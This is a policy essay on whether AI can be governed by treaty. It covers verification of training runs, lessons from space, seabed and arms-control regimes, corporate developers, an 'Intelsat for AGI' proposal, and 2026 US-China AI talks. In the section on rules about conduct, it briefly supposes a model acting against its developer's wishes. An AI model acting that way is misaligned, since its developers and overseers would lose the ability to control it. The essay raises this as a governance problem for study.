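Restricting where inspectors can go can still help by limiting what they see. The Korean armistice confined them to designated ports of entry, and the peace treaty between Egypt and Israel confined them to certain zones. In Antarctica, inspectors see few secrets anyway because governments keep few there. The same was true in orbit until satellites became part of ordinary military operations.

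### Whether AI falls in the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, where attempts to control military uses would face "insurmountable" challenges. They argue that any sign of a model's military purpose would be hidden in its code, and that governments would refuse to reveal the code because so many other weapons and products would depend on it.

Applying Vaynman and Volpe's theory to AI is an extrapolation, because their data leave out technologies like it. They excluded components such as microprocessors, along with technologies that improve other weapons, provide support or help to manufacture things. Their appendix briefly codes a few of these, and it gives semiconductors and high-performance computers low distinguishability and high integration, the same scores as the dead zone. But they say that counting such technologies would overstate support for the theory,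 because states would gain little from mutual restraint and so have never seriously considered limiting them. The codings therefore don't show what would happen if two governments feared AI enough to want limits.

Politics may also matter. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty caused by domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible.

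A large training cluster may also belong in a different cell from the models it produces. Vaynman and Volpe's criteria give a mixed result.

| Criterion | Trained model | Large training cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Physical appearance | A file that looks the same whatever its use | A large building with heavy cooling, which looks the same whatever it is computing |
| Development | Military and civilian versions can share most of their training | The same chips serve both |
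| Deployment | Anywhere with enough chips | A limited number of large sites |
| Speed of conversion | Immediate, or after a little more training | As long as it takes to load another program |
| Range of uses | Nearly every industry and many military tasks | Training and running models for all those users |
| Cost | Almost nothing per copy | About $300 million for 10,000 H100s at 2025 prices |

An AI model falls in the dead zone on every criterion. A computing cluster is expensive and easier to find than a model, but its owner can switch it from a permitted use to a forbidden one almost at once.

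The importance of telling military from civilian uses depends on what the treaty forbids. Vaynman and Volpe measure how easily observers can make that distinction, but a ban on all training above a certain amount of computation doesn't require it. Inspectors would only need to know how large the run was, though that is itself hard to determine. Such a ban would also stop harmless projects. Exceptions like those in the MIRI draft would bring back the problem of telling uses apart, because someone would have to confirm that a model trained for medicine cannot do much else.

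A computing cluster's integration with the armed forces and civilian industry is a harder problem than telling its military uses from its civilian ones. Nuclear technology's uses are also hard to tell apart, but states accept close inspection because nuclear sites are separate from the rest of their forces and industry. The chemical industry is a closer comparison. Nearly every part of the economy uses chemicals, but chemical weapons had only a narrow military role, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has an intrusive inspection system, although companies pressed for limits on it to protect their trade secrets. Wide civilian use alone therefore doesn't rule out inspections, and the armed forces' use of the same sites may matter more.

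Governments can influence how much military work a cluster does. Missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets when states put them in silos, away from their space programmes. A treaty could similarly require that the largest training runs take place in data centres that do no military or intelligence work. Inspectors would then learn much less about a country's armed forces, although the owners would lose some flexibility. Companies would still have commercial secrets to protect, and a government that wanted a powerful military model would have reason to refuse the treaty.

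### When better monitoring means better spying

Better instruments can make inspection more dangerous to the state that admits it, as Vaynman argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), so they may not solve the problem of the dead zone. Instruments that work from outside a country, such as satellites, help agreements because they reveal nothing the rival could not already see. Instruments that need the inspected state's consent help only if both sides can control what the instruments collect and prove that they have done so. For example, a camera with a fixed, low resolution is safer to admit than one whose resolution the inspectors can secretly raise.

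In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, extends the argument to AI. He considers a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China would declare any training run above a set amount of computation before it began. Both could continue development, but each would have some warning of what the other was doing. Daley assumes that both countries want this, and concedes that a country expecting a lasting advantage from a small lead would not.

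According to Daley, a large training cluster "sits uneasily between the cases" of missiles, which satellites can count, and biotechnology, which they cannot. To check the size of a training run, inspectors might ask about chip numbers, network traffic and the workload. They could then work out how fast a country can assemble computing power and which sites support its security agencies. Even a series of short reports could reveal when a laboratory runs its experiments, especially if analysts combined them with hiring records and satellite images. AI would make such analysis easier, and a rival could store the reports to analyze later with more capable systems.

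Daley thinks these problems reinforce each other. A government that fears spying releases less data, which leaves doubts about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use those doubts to demand more access, and their demands make the first government more afraid of spying.

His example of how politics settles such doubts is the 1963 negotiation over nuclear tests. Instruments couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Neither number followed from the science. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

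Daley's remedy, which he calls "filterability", is to separate the fact that inspectors need from the secrets around it. Inspectors would receive only the answer to the agreed question, and the inspected state could check what they had collected, kept and passed on. He also wants both sides to test the methods together before a treaty, so that later demands for access would be based on evidence.

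If a site with 10,000 chips reported each month only whether it had exceeded the limit, it would give twelve answers a year, whereas hourly records for every chip would amount to 87.6 million entries a year. However, someone or something has to read the detailed records to produce the monthly answer, so the two governments would have to trust the same device or office. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but says nobody has shown that the approach would withstand a determined state.

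The remedy has a precedent, which suggests that the spiral Daley describes is not inevitable. In the early 1980s the United States wanted to inspect Soviet missile facilities at any time and in any place. According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials eventually realised that they could not accept the same inspections of their own sites. They instead proposed closely monitoring a single factory, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. They knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. Both sides accepted the arrangement, and the treaty followed in 1987.

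The sensor worked because banned and permitted missiles differed physically. A training run above a limit differs from one below it only in how much computation it uses, so an equivalent sensor for AI would have to count operations reliably on chips that the inspected state owns. Counting operations is still simpler than working out what a model is for.

Some of the information Daley worries about, such as the location and power use of the largest data centres, is often public already, so declaring those sites would reveal little. Any filter would have to protect the activity records, which are actually secret.

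### Rules about conduct

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that when a technology falls in the dead zone, states should regulate what others do with it instead of what they build or own. Other governments can often see the effects of an action without inspecting anything, but they can respond only after the damage is done.

The Antarctic and space treaties already work partly this way, since they restrict what states do on the ice or in orbit without limiting their armies or arsenals elsewhere. An AI treaty could use this approach without treating AI as a place.

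Rules about conduct have also made some progress in space since the talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. The superpowers' missile agreements prohibited interference with the satellites they used to check compliance, though only in vague terms. In 2022 the United States promised not to destroy satellites in missile tests, and more than thirty countries have since made the same promise, though Russia and China have not. Others can check compliance fairly easily because a destroyed satellite leaves debris that radar can track. *The long shadow of the nuclear age on space security governance* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, recommends similar pledges not to interfere with satellites that support nuclear command or essential civilian services. It notes that present measures can help identify an object in orbit but cannot establish its owner's intentions.

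States could promise not to use AI models to attack hospitals or power grids. Victims would usually notice an attack, although proving who was responsible could be difficult. Some other promises are almost impossible to check. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, but no outsider can confirm that a government keeps that promise.

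A rule can also fail when everyone can see the violation. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but allowed states to own them. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s, and other governments did little in either case.

Responding after a forbidden use is tolerable if the damage is limited. A government can repair its systems and impose sanctions after a cyberattack, but it cannot undo the release of an engineered pathogen. Rules about conduct also do little about the risk that a model will act against its developer's wishes, since nobody would have decided to break the rule. For these risks, governments need some control before anyone uses the model, which brings back the problem of the dead zone.

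Daley's proposal is a compromise because it regulates the act of starting a large training run without limiting what anyone may build. It resembles the advance notice that the Antarctic Treaty requires for expeditions. Many governments have neglected their Antarctic reports even though they had little to hide, and a government with a valuable AI project would have a much stronger reason to stay silent. Daley therefore wants records made during training and quick inspections when something looks wrong, because a warning is too late once someone has copied the finished model.

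## Firms as developers, and the interests already invested

The critics' sixth premise is that AI is built by private companies, whose investors have already committed very large sums. They argue that a treaty would therefore have governments promise to restrain these companies instead of the governments' own expeditions and rockets.

The space and seabed treaties are good evidence against the premise's legal claim, that a government can't be held internationally responsible for what companies do. The evidence is mixed on the political claim, that governments won't want to restrain firms that earn and invest so much.

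In the spring, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Not all of that is for AI, but AI accounts for most of the growth. Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) that Anthropic's sales had passed a yearly rate of $65 billion by the end of July.

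About 22% of American firms use AI, up from 18% eight months earlier, according to Census figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis cites in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, but the share reporting any effect on operating profit had stayed at 37%. Much of the investment therefore depends on future profits, which may make investors more anxious about new rules.

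### Companies under the space and seabed treaties

Companies were already active in space and interested in the seabed when governments negotiated the rules. AT&T launched Telstar, a communications satellite it had paid for, in July 1962. That year the Soviet Union proposed that only states be allowed to operate in space, and the United States refused. As a compromise, Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty lets companies operate in space but makes states responsible for what they do.

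A government that lets its companies into space needs a way to license them. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses satellites' use of radio. Under the 1972 liability convention, the launching state must pay for damage that a company's satellite causes on the ground, even if nobody was at fault, so it has a financial reason to supervise its companies and make them buy insurance. Supervision sometimes fails. In 2018 a Californian start-up, Swarm Technologies, put four tiny satellites into orbit on an Indian rocket after the FCC had refused permission. The company later paid a $900,000 penalty.

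Seabed contractors need a sponsoring state because the International Seabed Authority cannot police a company in its home country. The sponsor has to pass laws that bind the company and enforce them. A company whose sponsor withdraws has up to six months to find another. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that rich and poor sponsors owe the same standard of care, since companies might otherwise register wherever the rules were weakest. In practice the Authority has accepted registration in a country as a sufficient link for sponsorship, which is how Nauru came to sponsor a company with a Canadian parent.

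The seabed negotiators also had to deal with existing investors. A resolution adopted with the Convention in 1982 gave priority in claiming sites to "pioneer investors" who had spent at least $30 million on seabed mining before 1983. France, Japan, India and the Soviet Union, or organisations they backed, registered. Four consortia of Western companies were also eligible, but instead of registering they obtained exploration licences in 1984 under the American law of 1980.

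An AI treaty could make a similar offer, for example by letting developers keep selling the models they already have. The seabed offer failed to attract the Western companies partly because they could turn to another government.

### The Metals Company's American application

The same American law now lets The Metals Company seek permission to mine without going through the Authority, which still has no rules for commercial mining. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up seabed mining. Shortly afterwards the company's new American subsidiary applied to the US ocean agency, NOAA, for two exploration licences and a commercial recovery permit, according to *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, an analysis by Alberts and Alegría for the environmental news site Mongabay. The company needed an American subsidiary because NOAA can authorise only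 American citizens and corporations, as Legal 500 explains.

NOAA told Mongabay that mining the deep seabed is a freedom of the high seas, like fishing or navigation, as long as miners show reasonable regard for other states. The Seabed Authority, the European Commission and some Chinese authorities dispute this.

The company replaced its first application for a mining permit in January 2026, when new NOAA rules let it apply for a licence and a permit together. It also enlarged the proposed area from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres. Reports differ on how close it is to approval. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026), a Reuters story from 9 November, says NOAA expects to decide on the licence and permit by mid-December.

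The Metals Company's own announcement three days later, *TMC Provides Third Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026), reports that by mid-December NOAA expects to decide only whether to certify the application. Certification would mean that the company has the money and technical ability to mine and that its plan meets legal requirements. NOAA had intended to decide by the end of October but wanted longer to read more than 1,600 public comments. After deciding on certification, it must still publish a draft environmental review, take more comments and make a final decision.

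As of November 2026, The Metals Company had no American permit to mine. It hopes to get one before the last quarter of 2027, when it plans to start testing its equipment at sea. Nobody has yet begun commercial seabed mining.

NOAA has certified a separate application by the company, for exploration only, in another area. Two conservation groups, one of them the Center for Biological Diversity, sued over that decision on 30 September. According to the Center's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), they argue that the agency broke the law by not letting the public see the studies and other documents behind the application.

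So the company is still subject to government supervision, but it has turned to the United States, which has its own licences, environmental reviews and courts. The Seabed Authority would lose control over part of the seabed if the United States goes ahead. Alberts and Alegría found that at least seven companies have filed about a dozen applications with NOAA since April 2025. In the main mining region, between Hawaii and Mexico, the areas that companies have requested or obtained from the United States equal about half the 1.23 million square kilometres under contract with the Authority.

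The case also complicates the argument about invested interests, because The Metals Company is small. At the end of September it had about $123 million available, including credit, an amount the four big American technology companies together plan to spend every hour and a half. If a company this small can help to undermine a treaty, the amount invested can't be what matters most. The Metals Company found a powerful government that wanted the minerals for its own reasons and had never joined the regime.

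Members of the Convention still have some influence because the company needs partners. It may send its first minerals to a processing plant in Japan, a member. Article 137 bars members from recognising rights to minerals taken from the Area outside the regime, so Japan would have legal grounds to turn them away, though it may not be willing to offend the United States by doing so.

An AI treaty would reach companies only through the governments that joined it. Most leading developers are in the United States and China. If either country stayed out, the treaty would miss much of the industry, and companies elsewhere could move there. If both joined, a developer that wanted to leave would need another country with enough electricity and staff, and the few chip makers could refuse to supply it.

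### A few companies or many governments

Some people expect AI companies to be easier to deal with than the members of a large treaty because there are fewer of them. Perhaps ten companies train the most capable models, and two governments have jurisdiction over nearly all of those companies. The Seabed Authority has many members, and they still have not agreed on a mining code.

Companies may also want a treaty if it binds their competitors. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, opposed limits on them until 1986, then supported international ones because rules in the United States alone would have helped its foreign rivals. But DuPont had less to lose than OpenAI or Anthropic, which have no business other than AI. The chemicals were a small part of DuPont's business, and it expected to sell the substitutes.

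Chesterman doubts that governments still have more power over AI than companies do. He thinks the most important divide in AI may be between public and private power, rather than between East and West or rich and poor countries. Companies released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University tracked in 2022. In 2021 the US government set aside $1.5 billion for academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. About 70% of new AI doctoral graduates now go into industry, compared with 20% two decades ago. Chesterman writes that corporate lawyers have "hopelessly outgunned" governments in cases about competition and intellectual property.

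These figures show that companies have most of the money and expertise, which makes it harder for officials to write good rules and check compliance, but not that companies can ignore the law. Chesterman compares today's technology companies with the East India Company, which controlled half of world trade in the early nineteenth century and had its own army. But Parliament ended its trading monopolies in 1813 and 1833 and its rule of India in 1858. Chesterman also acknowledges that authoritarian governments can use technology companies to strengthen their own power, so his argument applies less well to China.

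He also objects that bodies like the UN are often "ill-suited" to private members and often strongly opposed to admitting them. The General Assembly's first resolution on regulating AI, in March 2024, merely "encourages" companies to obey the laws that apply to them.

This would be a serious problem for a treaty that let companies help make the rules, but none of the three regimes does. The Seabed Authority signs contracts with companies but gives them no vote. Governments have included private members in other bodies when they wanted to. Since 1919 each country has sent four delegates to the conference of the International Labour Organization, who vote separately: two from the government, one for employers and one for workers.

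### The Intelsat model

Intelsat gave a private company an even larger role. Founded in 1964, it ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Its agreements governed a system its members owned together, so this precedent from space doesn't depend on space having no owner.

Governments signed one Intelsat agreement, and the organisations that invested in the network signed another. Most of these investors were state telephone services, but the American one was Comsat, a private company that Congress had created in 1962. AT&T and other telephone companies could own up to half of Comsat, which gave them a stake in a business they might otherwise have tried to run themselves. Members invested roughly in proportion to their use of the satellites and voted according to their investment.

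The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a similar organisation to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. His note for the research organisation Forethought, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), includes a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI".

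| | Intelsat | Proposed AGI project |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | A small group of mostly Western countries | The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany |
| American share | About 61% at first; a 40% cap on any member's votes from 1973 | 52% |
| Companies | Comsat invested and voted for the United States | Companies build the models under contract and may buy shares, but only countries vote |
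| Competing projects | Members had to consult Intelsat first | Members ban the most advanced training outside the project |

The proposal addresses the premise about firms by making them contractors and shareholders. Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind might do the work, but governments would decide when to release a model. The United States could settle ordinary questions alone, but major decisions, such as publishing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. To guard against an American takeover, each founder could shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be in the United States.

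MacAskill calls the specifics "almost certainly off-base" and doesn't plan to pursue this line of work for now. One weakness of the comparison is that in 1964 a country that wanted telephone calls by satellite could get them only through Intelsat, while governments today can already buy access to AI from several companies or download open-weight models. To attract governments, the project would have to offer much better AI or a real say in its development.

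The project would also be expensive. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if present trends continue, and he wants the project to pay for runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. The 52% American share of even a $1 trillion run would be $520 billion. Congress would have to find that money, or private investors would have to supply it without getting a vote.

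Intelsat's later history is another reason for caution. In 1984 the United States, its strongest member, decided that competition suited it better, and President Reagan allowed private American satellite companies to compete with Intelsat, which became a private company in 2001. American companies, and any president they persuaded, would have much more to gain by leaving a similar monopoly on advanced AI.

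The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up its own network in 1971. MacAskill would encourage China to join his project, and leaves Taiwan out of the founders partly for that reason, but he assumes the United States would not accept China as a founder. Intelsat is therefore a better precedent for allies who want to pool their companies' work than for an agreement between rivals, such as the Outer Space Treaty.

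### What governments and companies accepted in 2026

Laws already bind AI companies in some places. The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever the company is based. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could begin fining these developers in August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of $65 billion could be fined nearly $2 billion.

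American states have not gone as far. California's law makes the largest developers publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistle-blowers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company with $65 billion in annual sales takes in about every eight minutes. New York's RAISE Act, also aimed at the most advanced models, takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

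Governments can therefore impose duties on AI developers, including foreign ones, so the legal half of the premise is wrong. The political half has more support. None of these laws limits how powerful a model a company may train. In July 2026 the EU also postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, to December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Companies had asked for more time, although the technical standards they needed were also late.

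At the federal level, the United States has relied on company promises. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but nobody can enforce it in court.

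The accord supports the view that a few companies are easier to bring together than many governments, since most of the leading American developers signed it. But it is weak evidence that those developers would accept limits on what they build, and no Chinese company signed.

Voluntary rules can work when they suit the companies that adopt them. Antarctic tour operators formed an association in 1991, and its members agreed to land no more than 100 passengers at a time. The treaty parties adopted the same limit as a binding measure in 2009, but years later it still had no legal force because some governments had not approved it. The operators had good reason to keep to the limit, because crowds would spoil the wilderness they were selling. An AI company that slows down to be careful, however, may lose customers to a faster one.

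The United States and China also held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The Americans call it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said the talks should also help the two countries share ways of testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

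Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for AI to always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this. The two governments scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網).

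The promise about military decisions fits the critics' premise quite well, because it concerns what the two governments' own armed forces do. Neither president promised to restrain a company. The incident channel will still depend on companies, since many serious incidents would begin in their data centres and a government can warn its rival only about incidents it knows about. California requires developers to report incidents, but a voluntary accord can't force them to.

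Trump's position on wider rules is unclear. He said after the Shenzhen meeting that he and Xi both want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Three days before the two presidents met, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips, and China objected. Bessent said the military agreement would not affect the two countries' competition for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.
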